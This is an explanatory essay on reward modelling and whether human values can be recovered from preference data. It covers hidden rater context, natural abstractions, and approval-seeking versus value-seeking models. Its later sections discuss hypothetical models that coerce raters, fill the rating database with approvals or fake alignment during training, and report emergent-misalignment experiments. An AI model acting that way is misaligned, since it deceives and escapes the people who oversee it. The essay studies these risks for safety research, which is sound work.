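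In the example with long logs, by contrast, Lang and colleagues show that the ambiguity disappears, because the value of a sequence must be the sum of the values of its steps, which rules out every alternative. They also prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values, a more encouraging result than Skalse and Abate's for reward inference in general. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while a method given the rater's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. Real developers don't know their raters' beliefs, which differ from rater to rater.

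### Raters who differ in ways nobody recorded

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater was, which instructions they followed, or a passing error of judgement. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the other answers.

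Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training stops improving the scores when, for every answer y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of comparisons that y wins

where z ranges over the answers in the sample. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use an example with three kinds of rater and three summaries of different lengths to show what can go wrong. The table shows how much each kind of rater values each summary. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume each rater always picks the summary they value more and splits ties evenly.

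| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to rater 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to rater 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to rater 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but wins the most comparisons, so it gets the highest score. If raters instead choose with Bradley–Terry noise, as Shirali and colleagues assume, the medium summary still comes first, but only by 50.3% to 49.8%. A developer looking at the scores would conclude that people like medium summaries, even though two of the three raters strongly prefer something else.

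A comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Rater 1 prefers long to medium by three points and rater 3 prefers medium to long by one, but each contributes a single choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a chatbot advises school students on college admissions and most of its users come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many it gets.

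Borda scoring has some advantages. It favours answers that most people find acceptable and, as Halpern and colleagues note, marks down divisive ones, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks answers in order of average value if the hidden differences between raters affect all answers alike. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), even in the worst case there is a limit to how far the top-ranked answer's average value can fall short of the best, but this limit grows roughly with the square of how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value.

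The rule's dependence on the sample of answers is harder to defend. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters prefer one answer and half prefer another, and raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the sample reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the model that wrote the answers largely determines how often each one appears. Many developers also reduce each pair to a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head votes an answer wins and treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

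Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for effects of hidden context in HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons in 4%, and one trained on both in 25%. They then trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the separate datasets, but only 53% on the combined one. The drop shows that something unrecorded affects the choices, but not what it is.

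### What other evidence could settle

Some of this ambiguity comes from how developers collect comparisons, and better records would remove it. Suppose half the raters in a pool rank three summaries short, medium, long and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them medium, short, long and the other half rank them long, short, medium. Anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish these pools, although the medium summary is everyone's second choice in the first and either the best or the worst in the second. A full ranking from each rater would distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the mix of preferences takes rankings of at least three answers, though in this example two linked choices from each rater would be enough. Shirali and colleagues likewise found that pairing each choice with another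 by the same person allows a first correction to DPO.

Counterfactual pairs can establish whether length itself affects choices. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe what ordinary comparisons would need to show the same thing. Every combination of relevant features has to occur, because the effects of two features that always appear together can't be separated. Also, no unrecorded factor can influence both which answers people see and which they like. Chat data easily break this second condition. For example, medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do, so a reward model may wrongly predict that everyone likes it.

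A developer can avoid both problems by assigning prompts at random and changing one feature at a time. In the length example, raters shown two equally good answers, one 200 words longer, would pick the longer one 73% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a test of this kind, people mostly rejected the longer version. But even a 73% result would not have shown whether raters valued length or were just swayed by it.

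Expert checks can help show why raters prefer long answers. Suppose specialists verify both answers and raters see the verdict before they choose. If the weight raters give to length falls from 0.5 to zero, they were using length as a sign of accuracy. If it stays at 0.5, they like long answers for some other reason. Asking raters to repeat the same comparisons is less informative, because it exposes careless clicks but not a consistent bias.

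Raters can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, as the French voters were, so their explanations are useful only if there are grounds to believe them. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect the two differently while the underlying values stay the same. For instance, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. The method would miss any bias that affects both equally, which could include a liking for answers that look thorough.

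The theorem applies to this evidence too, because retests, informed choices and explanations are all behaviour, and all of them are compatible with a rater who wants nothing. Inferring values requires assuming that people's informed and considered choices are a better guide to their values than their hasty ones. Few would dispute that assumption, and it is enough to classify a preference for a confident but wrong dosage as an error. But it gives a developer no grounds to dismiss a preference for longer answers that remains after every check.

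## Why might human values be recoverable from data at all?

Comparisons alone cannot separate what raters value from what merely sways them, but reward models also learn from text. A reward model starts as a language model trained on trillions of tokens of text, in which people constantly write about what they want, what they regret and what they blame each other for. If that training already gives the model a concept of human values, the comparisons only have to identify that concept, which should take far fewer comparisons than teaching it from scratch.

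The best-known reason to expect such a concept is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners form the same high-level concepts because those concepts summarise what matters for predicting distant things. The alignment researcher John Wentworth applied it to human values in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*.

### From trees to values

Wentworth begins with a hypothetical simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so their values must be somewhere in it, just as they are somewhere in the people themselves. But we still wouldn't know where in the simulation to look. Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone does not define human values, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about behaviour.

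A molecular simulation of a forest likewise contains every tree without marking where any of them ends. Yet neural networks trained only to predict seem to learn to pick out trees. In networks of various designs, a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, becomes active in response to trees. Because this happens across designs and datasets, Wentworth infers that it is mostly due to trees themselves rather than to any particular network.

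Wentworth explains this by distance. The position of each cell in a tree affects its surroundings, but noise from air molecules hides those effects before they reach an observer across the valley. Only a small amount of information survives, such as the tree's size and kind. Anyone who wants to predict things far from the tree can therefore ignore nearly all the detail without making worse predictions. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about an object that is relevant far away, and if the summary hardly depends on exactly what counts as far away.

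The molecular simulation doesn't need such summaries because it keeps all the detail, but brains and neural networks have limited capacity and must compress. Wentworth expects different learners to compress in much the same way because the information that survives at a distance doesn't depend on the observer.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to some evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before they heard it. Researchers also find human concepts inside neural networks, and can often merge separate networks into one that works, which suggests that the networks represent things similarly. This is decent evidence that concepts converge in general, but little of it concerns values.

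Wentworth extends his argument from trees to human values by analogy. "Human" is presumably a natural abstraction, since knowledge about some people helps to predict others far away. Values are a property of humans, so he compares them to a tree's branching pattern. If the concept of a tree has a part that describes how trees branch, the concept of a human may have a part that describes what people value. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple embedding of human values, meaning one as easy to specify as the tree neuron. His largest source of doubt was how to treat properties of abstractions.

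That doubt is justified, because we can see how a tree branches, but we have to infer people's values from what they do, and the inference depends on assumptions about their mistakes. Wentworth also admits that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for inside a network. He further argues that noisy labels could lead a model to rely on its concept of values, but this argument works only if the model already has that concept.

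### A precise version: natural latents

The 2020 essay does not define exactly which concepts different learners must share. Wentworth and Lorell later supplied a definition. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a loaded die. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

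redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In real cases these conditions usually hold only approximately, and the theory measures the error in bits.

Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the rest. If the die lands on six 30% of the time, the share of sixes in each batch will usually be between 26% and 34%, so both batches give nearly the same estimate of the bias. The batches are also independent given the bias, which makes the bias an approximate natural latent.

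Other summaries of the rolls fail one condition or the other. A complete list of the first 500 rolls mediates trivially, because X₁ adds nothing to it, but nobody could reconstruct the list from the second batch. The most common face is easy to get from either batch, but it does not mediate. Even if we know that six is the most common face, unusually many sixes in the first batch are a reason to expect more in the second.

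The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latents to explain them. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is also natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. This is because Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's contains only shared information, since it can be worked out from either observation. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each.

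The theorem's conclusion still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly off. In a worked example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

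This gives the hypothesis a firm basis, but the other examples are a die, a simple random process, and a gas at equilibrium, whose temperature is the same in every part. Nobody has shown that human values satisfy the conditions. Even if they do, the theory treats two latents as equivalent when each determines the other. A complete description of what people want and the same description with every sign reversed determine each other, so the theorem does not distinguish a concept of human values from its exact opposite. The same reversed pair appears in Armstrong and Mindermann, but the ambiguity is less serious here because a few comparisons would settle the sign if raters mostly choose what they want.

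### Three claims about values

"Human values are a natural abstraction" can mean different things, and the evidence for them is unequal.

The most modest claim is that the things people value are natural abstractions. People care about forests, friends and honesty themselves, not just their own perceptions of them, and they seldom care about particular arrangements of atoms. Their values must therefore be expressed in high-level concepts, which other learners may also form.

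A stronger claim is that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would arrive at. That concept would include how much honesty matters relative to kindness and whose interests count.

The remaining claim is that a good model of humans contains their values, whether or not those values would interest any other learner. Similarly, hardly any civilisation would invent cricket, though any that counts will probably discover prime numbers. But anyone who has to predict what cricketers do next will end up learning the rules.

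Wentworth has since said that he endorses the modest claim and is agnostic about the stronger one. He says his 70% was for the modest claim together with the general hypothesis, and that he would now put that at 85% or higher. The original essay doesn't read that way, and he concedes that he explained the distinction poorly there. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though he isn't very confident of that. They might be natural only in an environment that consists mainly of human minds.

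For language models, the claim about models of humans matters most, because pretraining consists of predicting what people write. The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that "fairness" and "betrayal" help predict human text just as "tree" helps predict landscapes. So much of what people say depends on these concepts that the post's author struggles to imagine a simpler set that would predict it as well. The concepts don't need to be well defined, because a model could learn fairness as vaguely as people do.

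This is persuasive about individual concepts, but a reward model could start with an excellent concept of honesty and still have to learn from comparisons how much honesty should count. Length, layout and tone are probably natural abstractions too, because they are easy to recognise and useful for predicting text. So even if the modest claim is true, natural abstractions could help a reward model learn raters' habits just as much as their values.

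### Complexity, clusters and the gaps in the theory

Wentworth argues that something can be a complicated product of evolution and still be a natural abstraction. Trees are one example, because the concept "tree" leaves out most of their complexity. The argument responds to many people's first reaction, which is that human values are too complex and too parochial to be natural. On this view, they are a collection of impulses that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, and other kinds of mind seem to have no reason to converge on them.

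The reply answers the point about complexity but only partly answers the one about parochialism, because which abstractions are natural depends on the environment. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, though they learn the concept quickly once they do. A learner with no contact with humans would likewise gain little from representing human values. This limitation hardly matters for a language model, because its whole environment is text, most of it written by humans.

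A more serious objection is that values may form several clusters instead of one. Wentworth himself has said that large differences in values between cultures are the main kind of argument that makes him think human values are not a natural abstraction. There may also be several reasonable accounts of what one person values, and several ways to combine different people's values. Defenders can reply that disagreement requires shared concepts, since two people can hardly argue about how far liberty should give way to safety unless both know what liberty is. This reply defends the claim about the things people value, but it does not settle how much weight each of them should get.

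A weaker form of the hypothesis allows for this. Perhaps the world supports a limited number of useful abstractions, and different learners adopt different ones. A language model might then represent the values of many communities quite well, but a developer would still have to decide which of these representations to use as "human values", or how to combine them.

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of the theory as it then stood. They agreed that the difficulty of alignment depends greatly on whether AI systems and people learn similar concepts, but thought the theorems gave little support to the claim that they do. Wentworth accepted several of their criticisms.

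One limitation was that the theory concerns information, not how a learner represents it. Some functions scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly unscramble it, even though no two messages have the same scrambled version. In information theory, the message and its scrambled version contain the same information. The 2025 theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees that Alice's concept is some function of Bob's, but not that anyone could find or compute that function. This is probably the most damaging gap for a developer who hopes to locate human values inside a network.

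They also objected that the results relied on infinite limits, while ordinary concepts apply at moderate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The newer theorem largely answers this objection, since it applies to finite observations and allows for approximation. They complained about the shortage of experiments as well, and the existing evidence on whether neural networks converge was mixed. In one study, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations.

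They also object that what counts as redundant depends on how one divides the world into parts. This matters a great deal for rater habits. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. The position of each then reveals something about the position of the other. But one can also describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles, and those two quantities need not reveal anything about each other. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours dividing the world into local regions of space and time. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced, since physicists routinely use such midpoints. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division, so it does not settle the issue.

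Preference data have no such preferred division. We could look for what is shared between two batches of choices by the same raters, between two pools of raters, or between raters' choices and the rest of human life. Each division would give a different latent variable.

### Habits are real patterns too

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard for what makes a pattern real rules out the view that values are real features of people and habits are only noise around them. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the standard with pictures of 900 dots that show black and white bars with varying amounts of random error. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits, but if the bars are fairly clear, describing them and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Gładziejewski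 (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, summarizes this as the view that real patterns exist objectively because of mathematical facts about how far data can be compressed.

A taste for lists easily meets this standard. In Community Alignment, an answer in prose beats an equally long answer with a list only about 26% of the time, going by the estimates of Movva and colleagues. Listing the winners of such pairs one by one takes one bit each. Someone who knows the taste can use a shorter code, which needs on average:

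bits per choice = −0.26 × log₂ 0.26 − 0.74 × log₂ 0.74 ≈ 0.83

If a rule partly predicts people's choices between two options, a thousand choices can be recorded in about 830 bits instead of 1,000, plus a few bits to state the rule. The same rule also predicts new choices better than chance.

Dennett was defending beliefs and desires as real patterns in behaviour, and his standard also favours values, because they would compress raters' choices and much else that people do. But he also argued that different, equally real patterns can exist in the same data. In his example, two observers predict a woman's behaviour from different accounts of what she believes and wants. Both are usually right, and when they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other. Each attributes their own errors to noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one account correct.

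Two observers could explain the same rater's choices differently. One might say that she wants accurate answers but is sometimes distracted by layout, and the other that she likes tidy answers but sometimes notices an error. Both accounts may predict her choices well, so predictive success won't show which part of her behaviour to call her values. Dennett allows that some interpretations are still worse than others, because they can be defended only with absurd excuses.

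The conditions for a natural latent do not exclude habits either. Suppose raters choose by Δv + 0.5 × Δl, as in the previous section, and we divide one pool's comparisons into two large batches. Each batch reveals the combined score v + 0.5l, and the two batches are independent given that score. The combined score, which includes the habit, is therefore the natural latent, just as the bias is for the die. A perfect learner has every reason to form this concept, and any other learner that explains the same choices will have it too. The habit is as natural as the values, but it is a pattern in these raters and may not be found in anyone else.

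### Does agreement across rater pools pick out values?

Dennett saw that some patterns are spurious, and according to the philosopher James McAllister, he proposed using economy of description and projectability to recognise them. A pattern is projectable if it holds in new cases. A rater habit can pass this test because it holds in new choices by the same raters, so a harder test is whether a pattern holds for different raters in different conditions. If values are common to humanity and habits belong to particular pools of raters, whatever the pools agree on should be values.

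Movva and colleagues' results come close to this test, though they did not set out to run it. Preferences for jokes and an informal tone reverse from one pool to another, so the test removes them. A developer who wants to learn human values loses little by discarding them.

Preferences for direct answers and for structured formatting both recur across rater pools. The preference for direct answers plausibly reflects something people value, since almost everyone who asks a question wants it answered. The preference for formatting recurs just as consistently, but agreement across pools doesn't show whether people value structure or are only impressed by it.

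Agreement between rater pools is good evidence only if they reached it independently, and developers may have asked for it. In its guidelines for HelpSteer3, reproduced in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA told annotators that they should generally prefer answers made easier to read by appropriate paragraphs, lists and tables. Two pools given such guidelines will agree about formatting regardless of what their members privately think. Instructions can also weaken a habit such as favoring longer answers. In the same guidelines, NVIDIA told annotators that length should not directly affect the ranking in most cases, except to break a tie.

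Instructions can't be the whole explanation, because visitors to LMArena choose as they please and still favour headings, lists and bold type. But rater pools can share more than instructions and values. Raters judge answers on screens, often in a hurry, and many of the answers come from the same few companies' chatbots. If the better chatbots also use more lists, quality and list use will be confounded in every pool that judges them.

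The test also fails in the opposite way, by discarding things that are plainly matters of value. Whether to help someone do harm is about as clear a question of values as these datasets contain, but the test would discard it, along with the jokes, because the pools disagree about refusals. The test also could not have found a shared concern for accuracy, which is more likely to be a human value than tidy layout is, because Movva and colleagues had removed the questions with objectively correct answers.

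The taste for formatting is among the most consistent across rater pools, but it is by far the most divisive among the individual annotators of Community Alignment, where its estimated effect has a spread of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. A test that required individuals to agree would probably reject the taste for lists, but it would also reject every value on which people sincerely differ.

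Better datasets could reduce some of these problems, but not the problem of shared habits. Suppose three pools of raters give lists weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, and jokes weights of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.6 for lists and zero for jokes. The average for lists would be the same whether people value them at 0.6, or value them at 0.2 and a shared habit adds 0.4 in every pool. Adding more pools would cancel the local variation more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the value from the habit. This is Ferrara and colleagues' result, applied to pools instead of individual raters.

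When natural latents are applied to two rater pools, the two observations are the pools' choices. A latent that omits the pools' shared taste for lists can't explain why both keep choosing lists, so mediation requires the latent to include that taste. The table applies the same reasoning to the other ways of dividing the data. This argument is based on the definitions and evidence above and is not a published theorem.

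| Two parts of the data | What they share | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Two batches of choices from one pool | Values and all the pool's consistent habits | Careless clicks |
| Choices from two different pools | Common values and common habits | Habits of a single pool, and values on which the pools differ |
| Raters' choices and people's conduct elsewhere | Values and weaknesses that appear in both | Effects of the rating task |

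The last row is the most promising for recovering values, and it is closest to Wentworth's original idea that a natural abstraction summarises what matters far away. The French voters preferred text that appeared gradually on the screen, but we could presumably predict little from this about how they vote in elections or treat their friends. We could predict more from knowing that they were honest. A model that has learned from all kinds of human writing could therefore have a concept of honesty that did not come from ratings.

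But some habits extend beyond the rating task. People put lists in manuals and cookbooks, and they trust confident speakers in meetings as well as confident chatbots. Evidence from settings far from the rating task therefore filters out habits peculiar to rating, but not the weaknesses that raters share with everyone else.

A model would need people's own opinions of those weaknesses to recognise them as weaknesses, and human writing contains many. People warn each other about smooth salesmen, complain about padded reports, and describe how a confident expert misled them. Armstrong's optimistic scenario relies on the same material, once a few labelled examples have shown a learner how to interpret it. This material would help most with raters' preference for a confident tone and least with their preference for lists, because few people have regretted liking lists.

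## Would a model pursue human values or raters' approval?

Suppose pretraining has gone as well as Wentworth hoped and has given a language model a usable concept of human values. The model has probably formed a concept of approval too, because people write about what impresses others: which posts get upvotes, what makes a report look thorough, how a salesman wins over a customer. A concept of the rating process is a model's internal representation of what raters would approve, as distinct from what they value. On most prompts, acting on either concept would produce the same answer. A developer who trains the model on ratings wants it to act on its concept of values, but the ratings also reflect the raters' habits.

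### Wentworth's window

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth grants that any data about what people want are only a proxy for what they value, but he suggests that bad data might help. Very noisy labels are consistent with both human values and the process that actually produced the labels. A model that already has a simple concept of human values can then score well by using it as a proxy for that process, and may never learn to model the raters, even though doing so would predict the labels slightly better.

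For this to work, the labels must be good enough to show the model that human values are the concept to use, but too poor for it to learn how raters produce the labels. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

A rough calculation shows what its width depends on. Suppose raters again choose by Δv + 0.5 × Δl, and see two equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer. They pick the longer one 62% of the time. A model that knows only their values predicts 50% and needs one bit to record each choice, whereas a model that also knows the habit needs 0.956 bits. If a learner prefers whichever theory gives the shortest total description of theory and data, it will include the habit once

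number of comparisons > (bits needed to specify the habit) / (bits saved per comparison)

If specifying the habit takes 1,000 bits and each comparison saves 0.044 bits, the total savings equal those 1,000 bits after about 23,000 comparisons. If raters choose at random half the time, the longer answer wins only 56% of comparisons, the saving falls to 0.011 bits, and it takes about 92,000 comparisons.

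Noise therefore hides the habit for longer, but it also dilutes the evidence about quality to a similar degree, so the learner needs more comparisons to find out that values matter. The width of the window depends mainly on how much harder it is to specify the raters' habits than their values. A model that already has a concept of what raters like only has to select it, and if that takes 20 bits, about 460 comparisons are enough. The bit counts are invented, and neural networks do not literally minimise description length. Still, the more a model has learned about raters from pretraining, the narrower the window is likely to be.

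Wentworth expected most training objectives to miss the window, because a model would need only a little data to learn how they differ from human values. He put some hope in trial and error, where developers keep the models that seem to do roughly what people want. In 2020 he gave this path a 10–20% chance of working, assuming that the model already has a simple concept of human values. He thought that assumption was about 70% likely to hold, so his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was that trial and error would select models that only appear to work. The odds would improve, he thought, if researchers could find the concept of values inside a network and use it directly.

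### The best predictor of human answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, argues in item 20 of his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that ratings cannot teach human values faithfully. He says raters make regular, predictable errors that a short description can capture. The best explanation of their answers therefore includes these errors, and predicts high scores for cases that mislead them. He calls this "a fact about the territory, not the map", meaning that it holds whatever the learner's design.

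Wentworth discussed the item with Eli Tyre, another LessWrong writer, in the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. One reader of the dialogue offers an example of such an error. Most people, if asked how much they would spend to save a child from dying of leukaemia, will say there is no limit. No health service could act on that answer, but a model has to learn it to predict what people say.

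A reward model almost has to learn raters' habits, because developers train it to predict raters' choices, and leaving out a habit makes its predictions worse. But actual reward models don't predict raters perfectly. They inherit some values from the base model, as Christian and colleagues found, and they have biases that raters lack. A policy's rewards come from the reward model, so a policy that sought approval would learn what that model scores highly, which may include things no rater wanted.

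Yudkowsky also claims that perfectly maximising people's ratings would kill them. Wentworth points out that this claim is conditional and leaves open whether training on ratings produces a model that tries to maximise those ratings. Someone could accept all of item 20 and still expect a model trained on examples of happy and unhappy people to aim at happiness.

### Where the two concepts disagree

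In the dialogue, Wentworth expects a model to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labelled examples, but he doesn't expect its planning to aim at that concept. He thinks Yudkowsky would doubt that the model would even form that concept.

If a model did aim at the ordinary concept of happiness, Wentworth thinks the result might be all right. But he expects training on ratings to make it aim at the rating process, because doing so earns a higher reward wherever the two differ. In the earlier pair, answer A is better by 0.4 and B is 200 words longer. The raters' rule scores B 0.6 higher, so a policy that acts on values and writes A receives 0.6 less reward. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B relative to A by e^(0.6/0.1), or about 400. If the two concepts differ by this much on one prompt in twenty, acting on values lowers the average reward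 by only 0.03 points per answer, but the difference always favours aiming at the rating process, and the rewards on the other nineteen prompts favour neither concept.

This calculation shows which answers training favours, but not what in the model produces them. A policy that writes B may have a concept of raters' approval and act on it, or it may have the same goals as before plus a habit of writing at length. Both policies earn the same reward on prompts like these, but they behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. A policy with only the habit writes too much, while a policy that aims at approval looks for new ways to impress raters.

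Wentworth's examples all concern policies that aim at approval. What such a policy leads a model to do depends largely on what the model's concept of the rating process refers to. If it refers to what a person would think of a few snapshots of the world, the model has reason to make the snapshots look good and neglect everything else. If it refers to the actual raters, the model might lock them into suits that press the thumbs-up button. If it refers to the database of ratings, the model might fill the database with approvals.

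Tyre objects that training would penalise such acts heavily, for example by testing the model in simulations. Wentworth replies that the model could pass these tests without caring about the raters. In a simulation, it can predict that the real people outside would mark it down for coercing the simulated ones, so it refrains. Once it can reach the real raters, the same reasoning would lead it to coerce them. The model only needs an accurate idea of where its ratings come from, and doesn't have to deceive anyone or plan beyond the current task.

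If raters knew everything, training would no longer favor approval over human values, because pursuing either would receive the same reward. Wentworth says that some other factor, such as simplicity, would then determine which one the model adopts. Together with the window argument, this implies that moderately good labels are the worst kind. They are informative enough for a model to learn raters' habits but still reflect those habits, and most preference datasets probably have labels like this.

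### Could simpler values come first?

Tyre's main reply is about the order in which a model learns. Early in training, the model has no detailed theory of its raters. It learns that particular acts, such as stabbing, shooting and freezing people, are bad, and may generalise from them to a broader idea, such as respect for people's bodies. That idea seems simpler than a theory of the rating process, so the model could learn it first and still be guided by it later.

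Tyre acknowledges that his hope depends on the model generalising by the right amount. If it generalises too little, it might learn not to stab people with a pine-handled knife but fail to apply the rule to a birch-handled one. If it generalises too much, it treats every rating as a fact about the raters, and learns "don't hurt people" as a rule about what raters mark down.

It is also unclear why early values would survive further training. Tyre suggests that a model that understands its situation would have a reason to protect its existing values. It could predict the raters' mistakes and give the answers they want, so that training does not change its values, and then act on those values after release. Tyre himself calls this scenario bizarre. It would do little to reassure a developer, who could not tell this model from one that had wanted approval all along.

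In reply, Wentworth distinguishes built-in urges, like an animal's instincts, from planning towards a goal. He allows that early lessons such as "don't hurt people" could survive as urges, but he thinks an intelligence is general largely because it plans. Humans have a mix of both, and he expects AI systems to rely less on urges, though he says this depends on how they become powerful. Tyre is not convinced, because GPT-4 seemed fairly general to him and he guessed that it worked more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb.

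Pretraining weakens Tyre's argument about order. He assumes that the model learns how the rating process works only after it has acquired simpler values. But a language model is trained on text about people's judgements, good and bad, before it receives its first rating. If it already has concepts of both human values and the rating process, the outcome depends less on which formed first than on which one a small amount of further training connects to behaviour.

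Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputes the inference that a model will adopt a goal because pursuing it earns more reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded act, but doesn't specify a goal for the model to adopt. His main example is people, whose brains have a reward system that shapes what they learn. Most people still end up caring about their friends and children rather than about the activity of that system. A model rewarded for kind answers might likewise come to care about kindness.

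Turner's argument shows that a model need not pursue reward as such. But it is less useful for prompts where raters' approval diverges from human values, because there the reward strengthens whatever produced the longer or more flattering answer. Turner thinks the main danger is that rewards will instill values nobody wanted. One commenter on the dialogue finds his arguments persuasive for training like ChatGPT's, but not for systems that keep finding and using new information on their own.

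### What a little bad training can do

If pretraining gives a model compact concepts of good and bad conduct, a little training should be enough to switch the model from one to the other, and its behavior should change well beyond the training examples. This is roughly what happens in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what to do about boredom or an annoying husband, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%.

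The control experiments suggest that the model responded to what the code implied about the assistant's character. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think that the assistant's apparent intentions matter as well as the content of its answers. They also found the effect in a pretrained base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier training in good behaviour.

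In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They then searched for features that became more active after training on bad advice. In ordinary text, the most influential one activates on speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

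The misalignment caused by training on insecure code was easy to reverse. Training on at most 200 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it. A similar number of examples of correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original training, left only 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers. A single score per answer carries far too little information to specify a villain's character, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. This supports an assumption behind the window argument, that a weak signal can select a concept the model learned in pretraining. The support is equally strong whether that concept is human values or raters' approval.

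No human raters took part in these experiments. Language models wrote most of the training answers and judged the results. The answers were also wrong or dangerous, so they suggested a bad character in a way that a preference for lists doesn't. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start. The features they found represent kinds of speaker, many of them sarcastic, which is different from representing what people value.

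Betley and colleagues' models also misbehaved more when a question's format resembled the training examples, for instance when they had to answer in computer code. If the models were acting on a general concept of bad conduct, their misbehavior would not obviously depend on format.

### Values as directions inside a model

It is puzzling that training on AI feedback works when a model learns from its own judgements, since no new information seems to enter. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that pretraining encodes human values as directions in the model's internal space, but that the model makes little use of them when it writes. The written principles that guide its judgements, or constitution, bring them out. Training on the resulting judgements then changes the direction that guides the model's writing:

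new direction = w + λ × v_c

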